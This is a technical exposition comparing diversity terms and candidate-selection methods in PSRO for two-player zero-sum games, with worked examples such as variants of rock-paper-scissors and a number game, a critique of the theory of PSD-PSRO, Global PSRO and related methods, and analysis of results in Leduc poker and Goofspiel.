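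Suppose player 1 now considers adding improved scissors. Against player 2's population, it gets the same results as ordinary scissors, so the gamescape doesn't change. The two versions differ only against scissors, which player 2's population lacks. Yet improved scissors completes player 1's equilibrium strategy, an even mixture of the three improved moves, and raises the payoff that player 1 can guarantee from 1/5 to 1/3. The other candidate, an even mixture of ordinary and improved rock, enlarges the gamescape. But it never does better than improved rock, which player 1 already has, so the guaranteed payoff stays at 1/5.

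Their second example is a symmetric game with five strategies. The table lists each strategy's results against the other four:

| Strategy | Beats | Ties with | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | B and D by 1, C by 0.5, E by 4 |
| B | A by 1, C by 0.5 | None | D by 1, E by 4 |
| C | A by 0.5, E by 4 | D | B by 0.5 |
| D | A and B by 1 | C | E by 4 |
| E | A, B and D by 4 | None | C by 4 |

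The population is {A, B}, and the candidates are C and D. C earns 0.5 against A and −0.5 against B. An even mixture of A and B earns the same payoffs, so C lies inside the gamescape, at distance 0. D earns 1 against both. The nearest point of the gamescape is B's row, (1, 0), so D's squared distance from the gamescape is 1. Adding D also increases expected cardinality more, from 1 to 1.5, whereas adding C increases it only to 1.2.

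Suppose the challenger can now use any of the five strategies. A, B and D each lose to E by 4, so every mixture of the three does too. Adding D therefore leaves population exploitability at 4.

With C in the population, a player can mix B and C. If C has probability c, the relevant challengers earn:

- B: c/2, because it ties with itself and beats C by 0.5.
- D: 1 − c, because it beats B by 1 and ties with C.
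- E: 4(1 − c) − 4c = 4 − 8c, because it beats B by 4 and loses to C by 4.

The payoffs of B and D are equal at c = 2/3, where both are 1/3 and E loses 4/3. Including A doesn't help, so the worst-case loss is 1/3. The policy with no payoff novelty reduces the worst-case loss from 4 to 1/3, while the novel one doesn't reduce it.

Yao and colleagues give the figures as 0.17 and 2, which are half of 1/3 and 4, because the paper averages over the two players and adds the new policy to only one player's population. The other player's half is 2 in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison.

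The result depends on E, an exploit outside the population. Like the contorted blocker that the runner faced, E wins heavily, and the existing payoff table contains no sign of it. Without E, D would be the better choice, because it never loses to A, B or C and is therefore an equilibrium by itself. A finer comparison of payoffs against A and B would not reveal that C beats E and D loses to it.

The example is also weaker evidence about actual training than it may seem. The restricted equilibrium of {A, B} is all B, and the best response to B is E, which earns 4. E's payoffs are also far from the gamescape, at a squared distance of 25. If E were among the candidates, ordinary PSRO and PSRO with the gamescape distance would both choose it immediately. The choice between C and D only arises if the learner hasn't found E. That can happen in large games, where reinforcement learning finds only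 approximate best responses, but the theorem doesn't show how often, because it compares populations and doesn't follow an algorithm through a whole run.

D is still a useful policy, because an even mixture of C and D is an equilibrium of the full game and the population will eventually need both. Selecting for payoff novelty adds them in the wrong order, which matters if training stops soon afterwards.

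Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct approach. They estimate the population's exploitability after adding each candidate and keep the candidate that gives the lowest estimate. Between C and D, this method would choose C if the challenger trained for the estimate found E. If the challenger missed E, {A, B, D} would appear to have an exploitability of 0, and the method would choose D.

### Distance from the policy hull

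Yao and colleagues' remedy is to reward differences in policies instead of differences in payoffs. Their algorithm, Policy Space Diversity PSRO or PSD-PSRO, trains each new policy on the objective

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in\mathcal{H}(\mathfrak{P})}\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi')\Big]$$

where σ is the opponent's current mixture. The second term is the distance from the new policy to the closest mixture of existing ones. It should be 0 inside the hull and positive outside it.

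Measuring such a distance first requires describing each policy by a list of numbers. Yao and colleagues require that different policies have different descriptions, and that a mixture's description be the weighted average of its members' descriptions. Payoff rows fail the first requirement, because C and the even mixture of A and B have the same row of payoffs against A and B.

A list of action probabilities in each state fails the second requirement. Suppose one poker player always bets and then always calls a raise. Another never bets, but would always fold if it had bet and been raised. Choosing between them by a coin toss before the game gives a policy that bets half the time and always calls a raise after betting, because only the first player ever bets. But averaging the two players' action probabilities would give a policy that calls only half the time after a bet and a raise.

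The sequence form, an established way of describing policies in game theory, avoids this. It records the probability of the player's whole series of choices up to each action:

$$x(s,a)=\prod_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\,\in\,\tau(s,a)}\pi(\tilde a\mid\tilde s)$$

Here τ(s, a) is the player's own sequence of decisions leading to state s, followed by action a. The first poker player has an entry of 1 for "bet" and 1 for "bet, then call", and the second has 0 for both. The average entry for each sequence is 1/2, and dividing the second average by the first gives the correct calling probability of 1.

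The sequence form leaves out the opponent's choices and the effects of chance. It also omits what a policy would do in states that its own earlier choices rule out, as with the second player's fold. That omission is harmless because no opponent can bring about those states.

Listing every sequence is impossible in a large game, so Yao and colleagues choose a distance that they can estimate from play. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of action probabilities differs from another:

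$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(s))=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability in state s. If the new policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the old one uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. It is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes, though neural networks normally give every action at least a small probability.

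A full distance between policies has to weight the states somehow. Yao and colleagues weight each state by how likely it is to come up when the new policy plays against some chosen opponent b. The distance then becomes an average over sampled games:

$$\mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,b}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(s))\big]$$

Training then works as follows:

1. Sample several mixtures from the policy hull.
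2. Play the new policy against opponents drawn from σ, and record the states it reaches.
3. In those states, compare its action probabilities with those of each sampled mixture, and find the closest mixture.
4. Reward the new policy for its payoff in the game and, with weight λ, for its divergence from that closest mixture.

Step 1 uses the closest of a few sampled mixtures because finding the closest in the whole hull would require solving an optimisation problem each time. The sampled mixture is usually further away, so the bonus tends to be too large, and even a policy that is already a mixture of existing ones may receive some. The diversity term adds a modest amount of computation. In an experiment on Leduc poker, calculating it took 7.9% of the running time, compared with 59.9% for training best responses and 31.3% for filling in the payoff table.

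The choice of b matters more for finding exploits. The sequence form includes every state that a player's own choices allow, whatever the opponent would have to do to reach it, but the sampled distance weights each state by how often b leads the game there. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues assume that b gives every action a positive probability, but in their experiments they set b equal to σ, the opponent's current mixture, which may take some actions very rarely or never.

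The occupancy term had the same limitation. If all the current blockers stay upright, the term can't encourage a runner to try something new around a blocker lying on the ground.

Yao and colleagues mention a uniformly random opponent as another possible b. It would reach every state in principle, but if it had three options at each move, a state that required 20 particular moves from it would come up about once in 3.5 billion games.

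### What a larger hull guarantees

Yao and colleagues summarise their theory as a chain: greater diversity by their measure means a larger hull, a larger hull means lower population exploitability, and lower population exploitability means a population closer to equilibrium. The second step is too strong, because their Proposition 3.2 proves only that if one hull contains another, the outer hull has no higher population exploitability than the inner one. McAleer and colleagues are more careful in their paper on Anytime PSRO, describing exploitability as "monotonically non-increasing". *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) still repeats the stronger claim that enlarging the hull reduces population exploitability.

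A useless move is enough to show the difference. Start with rock and paper, and consider adding either scissors or the resigning policy from earlier, which loses by 1 to every other move:

| | Rock and paper | With scissors | With resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy hull | Line segment | Triangle | Triangle |
| Expected cardinality | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Population exploitability | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

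Adding scissors enlarges the hull by the same amount as adding resigning, and either one raises expected cardinality to 1.5. Adding scissors lets the population play the equilibrium. Resigning can't improve any mixture, because every challenger does at least as well against it as against rock or paper. With resigning added, the least exploitable mixture still plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and loses 1/3 to the best challenger.

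PSD-PSRO's objective includes payoff as well as distance, which should keep useless moves out. In this example, the current mixture is all paper, so scissors earns 1 and resigning earns −1. The two are equally far from the hull, so scissors scores higher whatever the value of λ. In games with many decisions, a losing policy can be further from the hull than a good one. It then scores higher only if λ times the extra distance is greater than the payoff it gives up. A small enough λ prevents this, but also weakens the diversity term. *Conflux-PSRO* (2024) argues more broadly that diversity terms easily pull the best response away from maximising reward and often expand the population blindly.

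But a small λ doesn't restore the guarantee, because even a true best response may fail to lower population exploitability. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 10, and the higher number wins 1 point. If the population contains only 1, all the other numbers are equally good best responses and equally far from the hull. A learner might therefore add 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The hull grows each time, but population exploitability stays at 1 until the learner adds 10, because every mixture of lower numbers loses 1 point to 10.

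Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, noticed that the least exploitable mixture may change little from one round to the next, so policies trained against it may not be varied enough. In their tests, it performed worse as a training target than less extreme choices.

The convergence theorem for PSD-PSRO has two parts. First, as long as population exploitability is above 0, adding an exact solution of the objective enlarges the hull and hence reduces population exploitability. Second, if no solution enlarges the hull any further, the population contains an equilibrium. The first part is wrong about the reduction, because in the number game the hull can grow without reducing population exploitability, but the rest of the argument is sound. Any policy in the hull has a distance of 0, so its score is just its payoff. If the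 restricted equilibrium is not an equilibrium of the full game, at least one player has a best response that earns more than anything in that player's hull, and the distance term can only add to its score. The highest-scoring policy must therefore lie outside the hull.

This proof relies on the best response and would also work without the diversity term. Yao and colleagues prove separately that ordinary PSRO keeps enlarging the hull until population exploitability reaches 0. The theorem is still useful because the rectified response does not always converge and no comparable proof existed for the other diversity terms. It shows that this diversity term does not prevent eventual convergence, but it doesn't show that the term speeds convergence up.

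### The five strategies again

The game with strategies A to E is also a useful test of the new term. Suppose again that the learner has missed E and must choose between C and D. Their action probabilities are equally far from the hull of A and B, so the choice depends on payoff. The current mixture is all B, against which D earns 1 and C earns −0.5. PSD-PSRO therefore adds D, just as payoff novelty would. The hull grows, but population exploitability stays at 4. C counts as new under the hull distance, which it did not under the gamescape distance, but this gives no reason to prefer it to D.

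Diversity terms do better in the next round. The restricted equilibrium is now all D. If the learner still can't find E, the best payoff it can find against D is 0, from either D or C. Ordinary PSRO would find no improvement and could stop, leaving population exploitability at 4. With any positive λ, PSD-PSRO would add C, because C earns as much as D and lies outside the hull. The population then contains the equilibrium mixture of C and D, and population exploitability falls to 0, although the learner has never seen the exploit. The gamescape distance and expected cardinality would also favour C. The best theoretical argument for diversity terms seems to be that when several policies look equally good against the known opponents, adding those that differ from the current population may protect against an unknown opponent.

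However, PSRO still has to choose a mixture, and the payoff table without E doesn't show which mixtures are safe from E. In this restricted game, all D is an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of C and D that plays C up to two thirds of the time. Only those that play C at least half the time are safe from E. A solver that keeps choosing all D would lose to E by 4, even though the population exploitability is 0. A low population exploitability means that a good defence is available, but the solver may need information about the attack to select it.

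In *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), McAleer, Wang and colleagues point out that adding an equilibrium policy, which is often a mixture, lowers population exploitability the most. If the population contains only rock, adding paper lowers population exploitability from 1 to 1/3, while adding an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors lowers it to 0. The mixture is closer to rock than paper is, since it plays rock a third of the time. Finding an equilibrium policy is as hard as solving the game, so they train a rough approximation and add it alongside the usual best response. They argue that the diversity methods of the time had the same problem as ordinary PSRO, because those methods also added pure best responses.

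### Experiments with PSD-PSRO

The experiments support the new term better than the theorem does. Yao and colleagues varied λ in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, and in the mixture game with seven humps. In Leduc poker, exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, including ones that no training run produced. The table shows the exploitability of the final populations, with standard errors from three runs in poker and five in the mixture game.

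| λ | Leduc poker | Mixture game (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 ± 0.017 | 40.88 ± 2.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 ± 0.027 | |
| 0.5 | 0.356 ± 0.012 | |
| 1 | 0.398 ± 0.030 | 2.81 ± 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.412 ± 0.042 | 1.72 ± 0.54 |
| 3 | | 2.87 ± 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.664 ± 0.062 | 3.73 ± 0.77 |
| 10 | | 4.31 ± 0.67 |
| 50 | | 8.22 ± 1.73 |

With the diversity weight λ at 0, the algorithm is ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker, the best weight reduced exploitability by about 40%, and every weight from 0.1 to 2 helped. The method therefore doesn't seem to need very precise tuning there, although a weight of 5 removed the benefit. Exploitability at 5 was somewhat higher than with no diversity term, but with only three runs this difference could be chance.

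The improvement in the mixture game is far larger, and even a weight of 50 did much better than none. But Pipeline PSRO, which has no diversity term, had already scored 2.34 in the seven-hump version used by Liu, Yu and colleagues. The two papers' set-ups may differ, but a score of 1.72 ± 0.54 isn't clearly better than 2.34.

Both columns have their minimum at an intermediate weight, as one would expect if a moderate bonus helps the learner avoid near-copies of existing policies while a large one makes it give up too much payoff. Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing λ in advance. Their main comparison in Leduc poker used λ = 0.1, although λ = 0.5 did better in the sweep, so the comparison doesn't show the method at its best setting.

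They also compared PSD-PSRO with other versions of PSRO, and it reached the lowest exploitability and population exploitability on the table of 888 AlphaStar policies and in Leduc poker. In Goofspiel, players use the cards in their hands to bid secretly for a series of prize cards. Every fixed way of bidding has a simple counter, such as bidding one rank higher, so the game is strongly cyclic. With five cards each, the researchers could compute exploitability exactly, and PSD-PSRO again did best. With eight cards they couldn't compute it, so they played the finished agents against one another. PSD-PSRO won 57.8% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO and 64.2% against the rectified response.

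Those win rates are harder to interpret than the Leduc results. Pipeline PSRO beat ordinary PSRO 53.1% of the time but did worse against PSD-PSRO than ordinary PSRO did, which can easily happen in a cyclic game. Beating three particular agents also doesn't bound how much a new opponent could win.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether rewarding distance from the hull works better than rewarding payoff novelty. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, the only other diversity method tested was the rectified response. Yao and colleagues left out expected cardinality because the existing method did not scale to reinforcement learning, and Liu, Jia and colleagues' combined terms because the code for complex games was unavailable. They compared PSD-PSRO with those two methods only on the AlphaStar table and the mixture game. In both, each player makes a single decision, so there are no later states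 for an opponent to exploit.

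## Do diversity terms help when every method gets the same training budget?

Instead of adding a diversity term, developers could use the same training budget to choose a better mixture of opponents, or to train several candidate policies and keep only the most useful. Zhang and colleagues compared these options by giving every method the same number of game steps. Their own method, Global PSRO, picks the new policy that most reduces the population's estimated exploitability.

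### Why a best response can be a poor addition

The method grew out of their theorem that a solver may have to add every strategy in a game if it picks the mixture from the restricted game's payoffs alone. To prove it, they build the game while the solver is running. The solver has only the results between policies already in the population, so they can choose the other payoffs after seeing each mixture. Each time, they add a strategy that beats all the earlier ones. It is the best response to the current mixture but not to any previous one, so the loop could not have found it sooner. The last strategy beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium. If the solver's mixtures don't lead to enough new strategies, the loop never reaches equilibrium.

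A variant of the earlier number game shows how this can happen with a Nash solver. Players again name a number from 1 to 10, and the higher number wins. But now a number wins by 1 against the number directly below it, 10 wins by 0.9 against every number from 1 to 8, and all other wins are by 0.5. At equilibrium, both players name 10.

If the population contains only 1, the best response is 2, which earns a payoff of 1, while 10 would earn 0.9. The restricted equilibrium then plays only 2, and the best response to that is 3. The loop adds the numbers in order and reaches 10 last. Until then, population exploitability stays at or above 0.9. PSD-PSRO would follow the same path, because 3 and 10 are equally far from the hull of 1 and 2, and 3 earns more against the current mixture.

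An even mixture of 1 and 2 would have led straight to 10, which earns 0.9 against it. The next best response, 3, earns 0.75, and no other number earns more than 0.5. The best response is 10 for any mixture of 1 and 2 that plays 1 between 20% and 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such shortcuts can exist even in games designed to be hard for a particular solver. If the equilibrium uses S strategies, a different solver can reach it within S + 2 iterations, however many strategies the game has. That solver isn't practical because it needs to know the full game, but its existence means the slow progress comes from the choice of mixture, not the game itself.

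Anytime PSRO is a practical way to choose a better mixture. It adjusts the mixture continually while a challenger learns to beat it, which steers the mixture towards the least exploitable one the population allows (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024, *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*). This takes no more game steps than ordinary PSRO. In the number game, the least exploitable mixtures of 1 and 2 are those that play 1 between 20% and 90% of the time, so the challenger would normally learn 10.

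Anytime PSRO still responds to only one mixture per round and adds whatever best response it finds. McAleer and colleagues give the example of a large version of rock-paper-scissors in which every move is equally likely at equilibrium. Any method that adds only pure best responses must add every move to reach that equilibrium, however well it chooses its mixtures.

### Testing candidates before adding them

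Global PSRO trains against many mixtures at once and then compares the results:

1. Form 16 mixtures of the current population. One comes from an ordinary solver, such as the restricted game's Nash equilibrium, and the other 15 are random.
2. Train a single network to respond to all of them. The network receives the mixture as an input, so it can act as a different policy for each one. This gives 16 candidates.
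3. Provisionally add each candidate to the population and look for the least exploitable mixture of the result. As in Anytime PSRO, the mixture adjusts while a challenger trains to beat it. The challengers also share a network. Each challenger's winnings give an estimate of population exploitability.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest estimate, and also add the challenger that trained against its mixture.

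In the number game with a population of 1 and 2, a random mixture has a 70% chance of leading to 10, so the chance that none of the 15 random mixtures leads to 10 is about one in 70 million. Step 3 then easily separates the candidates, because adding 3 leaves population exploitability at 0.9, while adding 10 reduces it to 0.

The estimates in step 3 can be too low if a challenger has not trained enough. The method therefore corrects them:

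$$\text{score}_k=\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_k+(1-p_k)\big[\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\text{old}}-u(\beta_k,\rho_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here p_k is the weight the new mixture gives to candidate k, β_k is the challenger, and ρ_old is the least exploitable mixture found before the candidate was added. If p_k is close to zero, the new mixture is essentially a mixture of old policies, so its exploitability cannot be lower than the old population's. A lower estimate probably comes from a weak challenger. The term in brackets measures how much less this challenger wins against the old mixture than the previous challenger did, and the score rises by most of that amount.

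Unlike the diversity terms, this procedure credits a candidate for protecting against policies outside the population. But as with strategy E, the credit depends on the challenger finding the attack in its limited training.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how long the procedure takes on some of their worst-case games, assuming exact best responses. The expected number of policies added, T, satisfies

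$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le\min\Big\{2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},\;N-1\Big\}$$

where N is the number of strategies in the game, K is the number of mixtures, and c is the smallest chance that a random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. With one equilibrium strategy and very many mixtures, the bound is 4, whereas the solver that the game was built to defeat needs at least N − 1.

However, c may be tiny. Random mixtures also become more alike as the population grows. With 30 policies, the largest weight in a uniformly random mixture averages only about 13%, so the method would rarely find a response that is best only when one or two policies make up most of the mixture.

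### PSD-PSRO against plain PSRO

The largest game in the comparison was Goofspiel with 13 cards. The budget includes every game step a method uses to train, fill in the payoff table and test candidates, but not the steps used for the final measurement. One training run takes 2.4 million steps, so the smallest budget in the results, 19.2 million steps, equals eight runs, and the largest, 153.6 million, equals 64. Global PSRO's 16 candidates share one run, so each gets 150,000 steps on average.

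PSD-PSRO and plain PSRO each used four ways of choosing the mixture. Besides the Nash equilibrium, these were a uniform mixture of all the policies and two methods based on models of evolution, AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics (PRD). The table shows estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

| Mixture | Plain PSRO, 19.2 million | PSD-PSRO, 19.2 million | Plain PSRO, 153.6 million | PSD-PSRO, 153.6 million |
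|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.579 ± 0.086 | 0.670 ± 0.007 | 0.193 ± 0.044 | 0.211 ± 0.028 |
| Uniform | 0.500 ± 0.048 | 0.554 ± 0.048 | 0.230 ± 0.001 | 0.149 ± 0.021 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 ± 0.060 | 0.599 ± 0.010 | 0.178 ± 0.054 | 0.160 ± 0.006 |
| PRD | 0.667 ± 0.046 | 0.739 ± 0.054 | 0.366 ± 0.013 | 0.309 ± 0.001 |

Zhang and colleagues report results for four mixtures at eight budgets, which makes 32 comparisons. PSD-PSRO had the lower exploitability in only eight of them, six of which were at the three largest budgets. It did worse with all four mixtures at the smallest budget, and better with all except Nash at the largest.

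Many of these differences are within the noise. At 19.2 million steps, the ± ranges are clearly separate only for AlphaRank, while those for Nash just touch. At 153.6 million, the ranges are separate for uniform and PRD, and both differences favour PSD-PSRO. The differences for Nash and AlphaRank at that budget are only 0.018, well within the spread.

The paper describes the ± figures as variances, but they are more likely standard deviations. A variance of 0.044 would mean a standard deviation of 0.21 around an average of 0.193, which is implausible for a quantity that can't be negative. If they were variances, hardly any difference in the table would be large compared with the spread.

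The estimates also contain some error. Population exploitability can't rise as a population grows, but the estimate for plain PSRO with a uniform mixture rose from 0.200 at 115.2 million steps to 0.254 at 134.4 million. That rise of 0.054 is not much smaller than PSD-PSRO's biggest final advantage, which was 0.081 with the same mixture.

The diversity term probably slows the population's early progress and helps somewhat later on. With AlphaRank, for example, plain PSRO stopped improving at around 0.17, while PSD-PSRO was behind until the last measurement but still improving. A longer experiment might favour the diversity term more clearly, and so might a different diversity weight, since the results cover only one per game (0.03 here). All the methods also trained with a small entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable actions, so even plain PSRO had some encouragement to vary its play.

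The choice of mixture affected exploitability more than the diversity term did. At the largest budget, plain PSRO's exploitability ranged from 0.178 with AlphaRank to 0.366 with PRD, a much wider gap than any the diversity term produced.

### Global PSRO's results

Global PSRO finished at 0.046 ± 0.016, far below PSD-PSRO's best result of 0.149, and the ranges don't overlap. It had already reached 0.150 at 57.6 million steps, so it needed less than 40% of the budget to do about as well as the best version of PSD-PSRO did with all of it.

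Other methods without a diversity term also did about as well as PSD-PSRO. NeuPL, which stores the whole population in one shared network, finished with an exploitability of 0.132 ± 0.041 when used with AlphaRank. At 19.2 million steps, it had the lowest exploitability of any method, 0.244, compared with 0.305 for Global PSRO. Anytime PSRO started faster than plain PSRO, reaching 0.404 at the smallest budget, but it hardly improved after 38.4 million steps and finished at 0.191.

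Because NeuPL also uses a shared network, its results suggest that sharing explains only part of Global PSRO's advantage. To find the source of the rest, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time in four smaller games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel with five cards. Results worsened most when they trained a single candidate against the ordinary solver's mixture, or trained the usual 16 candidates but chose among them at random. Replacing the estimates of population exploitability with exact values improved results only modestly, so the estimates were already good enough for choosing candidates in these games.

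The random-choice version is the most relevant to diversity terms. It trains against as wide a range of mixtures as the full method, so its candidates are equally varied, but it loses much of the benefit. Varied candidates seem useful mainly because they give the selection step something to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues also tried generating candidates with a diversity term. They gave each candidate a random diversity weight between 0 and 0.1 and left the selection step unchanged. This improved Global PSRO overall, but the gains were largest in Leduc poker and smaller or inconsistent elsewhere.

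This seems a better use of a diversity term than adding every policy it produces. The candidates cover a range of weights, so nobody has to find the right one in advance. The selection step can also reject a policy that earned its diversity bonus by losing in a new way, such as the resigning policy, because adding it doesn't lower the population's exploitability.

### Do diversity terms weaken the best response?

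*Conflux-PSRO* argues that diversity terms pull best responses away from winning, and its main illustration is a chase on a small grid. A human moves one square at a time towards a shelter, and a monster can move up to two squares in a straight line. The human has three policies, but with each one the human eventually runs too far in one direction and gets caught. Choosing one at random before the game doesn't help, but a human who switches from one policy to another at the right square escapes.

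The proposed method therefore trains a routing policy that selects which of several existing policies to follow in each state. It then trains a single network to imitate the combination and adds that network to the population.

To measure the benefit, the researchers took populations that PSD-PSRO had built and repeated individual iterations with the new method. They compared the two policies from each iteration over 1,000 games against the same opponent mixture. The new method's policy earned more in nearly every iteration. In Goofspiel, where a player can win at most 1, the average improvement was about 0.2.

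So PSD-PSRO's policies were well short of true best responses, but the diversity term may not be the reason. Reinforcement learning often stops short of a best response even without one. Running the same training with a diversity weight of 0 would have tested whether the term was responsible. The new method also trains an opponent, a routing policy and the imitating network in each round, while an ordinary round trains only one policy. The extra training could account for some of the improvement.

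The method also relies on diversity. It picks policies for the router partly by their distance from one another, and it rewards the imitating network for differing from the population. When the researchers removed the diversity term, performance fell considerably. Their results support the claim that best responses should be stronger, but not dropping diversity.

### Other recent comparisons

*Simulation-Free PSRO* is designed to save running time by not filling in the payoff table, a step that can take longer than training. In a four-player game with ten policies per player and 1,000 simulations per combination, adding the tenth policies requires about 3.4 million simulated games, compared with roughly 10,000 to train one best response. The method keeps at most 30 policies and uses results from training to decide which one to discard.

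The researchers tried adding PSD-PSRO's diversity term to this method. They kept it in Leduc poker but left it out in Goofspiel, where they found no positive effect. Among the existing methods they tested, PSD-PSRO was the best in Leduc poker and three-player Goofspiel, while Anytime PSRO was the best in two-player Goofspiel. They also found that resetting the learning algorithm's optimiser at each iteration generally improved PSRO variants, and that most public code doesn't reset it. Modest differences between methods in separate papers may therefore come from implementation details like this one.

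Diversity terms have helped most consistently in Leduc poker. Yao and colleagues found a clear benefit there, Zhang and colleagues got their largest gains from diverse candidates there, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* kept the term there. Results in Goofspiel are mixed, even though it is strongly cyclic and diversity terms are supposed to help with cycles. How cyclic a game is doesn't seem to reliably predict whether a diversity term will help.

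Several other methods have made progress by changing something other than diversity. McAleer and colleagues tested Self-Play PSRO, which adds an approximate equilibrium policy alongside each best response. Given the same amount of game experience, it was much less exploitable than PSRO and Anytime PSRO in early iterations on Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. The added policy is an average over many stages of its own training, and adding only the final stage worked less well. But Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, so its advantage is greatest when training has to stop early.

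In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code that chooses PSRO's mixtures, and kept the versions that did best on four training games. The resulting solver includes a different kind of diversity bonus, which gives extra weight to policies the mixture currently uses little and shrinks from 0.05 to 0.001 over 75 iterations.

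The researchers then looked for parts of the solver they could remove. Dropping the schedules that changed its settings over time, including the one for the diversity bonus, lowered exploitability in games outside the training set by about 4%. A much simpler solver without the bonus lowered it by about 13%. The bonus evidently wasn't necessary, but this doesn't show that it was harmful, since the simpler solver differs in other ways too.

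*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) changed only the weight that a new policy receives when it joins. An earlier method, Online Double Oracle, resets all the policies to equal weights at that point. The new method instead calculates how the new policy would have done against the opponent's past play and gives it the weight it would have built up. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the new one is played half the time and the other two keep their 2:1 ratio. With a suitable discount on past results, this substantially reduced exploitability in limited runs, and in some cases it also found better populations.

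### What the test games can show

Nearly all of these experiments use games small enough for researchers to compute exploitability exactly. McAleer and colleagues count 9,457 states in Leduc poker, and Li and colleagues had to limit their tests to games with fewer than 350,000 information states, the situations a player can tell apart. Exact exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, so when a diversity term lowers it in Leduc poker, the improvement is real.

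Goofspiel with 13 cards is too large to calculate population exploitability exactly, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by training a challenger for longer than usual. Global PSRO chooses its policies with a shorter version of the same procedure. If such challengers tend to miss some kind of attack, Global PSRO could leave the population open to it, and the final measurement would miss it too. The exact results in the smaller games make this less of a worry, but they can't rule it out in the larger one.

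Small games are also a poor test of whether diversity terms lead training into neglected states. In a game with a few thousand states, ordinary exploration can reach most of them, so the main difficulty is finding the right balance of strategies. In Go or StarCraft, any population will visit only a tiny fraction of the possible states. A diversity term might help more there, or it might waste more training on unfamiliar states that contain no exploits.

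## What do entropy bonuses cover?

Diversity terms in PSRO compare each new policy with a stored population. Entropy bonuses are simpler, because they need only a probability distribution. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options:

$$\mathcal{H}(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With four options, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers have rewarded the entropy of one policy's actions, of a population's average policy, and of the states reached during play, but only the last of these measures state coverage directly.

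### Actions, populations and states

With an action-entropy bonus, an agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where R is the game's reward and α is the weight on entropy. The agent earns more for keeping several actions likely in the states it visits. Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, applies this bonus to a single policy, as *PECAN* (2023) explains in contrasting it with population methods.

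Population entropy first averages the action probabilities of all n policies in a state, then takes the entropy of that average:

$$\mathrm{PE}(s)=\mathcal{H}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses this bonus to train varied partners for a cooperative game.

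State entropy uses the same discounted visit frequencies as the occupancy measure, but leaves out the actions:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad \text{bonus}=\mathcal{H}(d_\pi)$$

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, train agents on this quantity alone, with no reward from the task.

Population entropy can be high because the policies differ from one another or because each policy acts randomly. Suppose one policy always goes left and another always goes right. Each has an action entropy of 0, but their average is an even split, so the population entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Two identical policies that each go left or right with equal probability also have a population entropy of 0.69.

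Action entropy can make separately trained agents more alike. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They found that raising the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.05 often led different training runs to the same strategy. In one kitchen, agents trained with different weights could not work together.

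### Twenty correct choices in a row

In a hypothetical corridor, an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each among four actions. After one mistake, it spends the rest of the episode in a waiting room, where it still picks among four actions but none has any effect. The agent gets no reward along the way. A uniformly random agent reaches the end with probability 1/4²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. At 1,000 episodes a second, that would take about 35 years on average.

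The table compares this agent with one that always chooses correctly. State entropy here weights all 21 moments of an episode equally, from the start to the state after the last choice.

| | Random agent | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy in each state visited | 1.39 | 0 |
| State entropy | 0.28 | 3.04 |
| Chance of reaching the end | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 |

The random agent has maximum action entropy in every state it visits, so increasing the weight α can't improve its coverage. It spends about 94% of its time in the waiting room.

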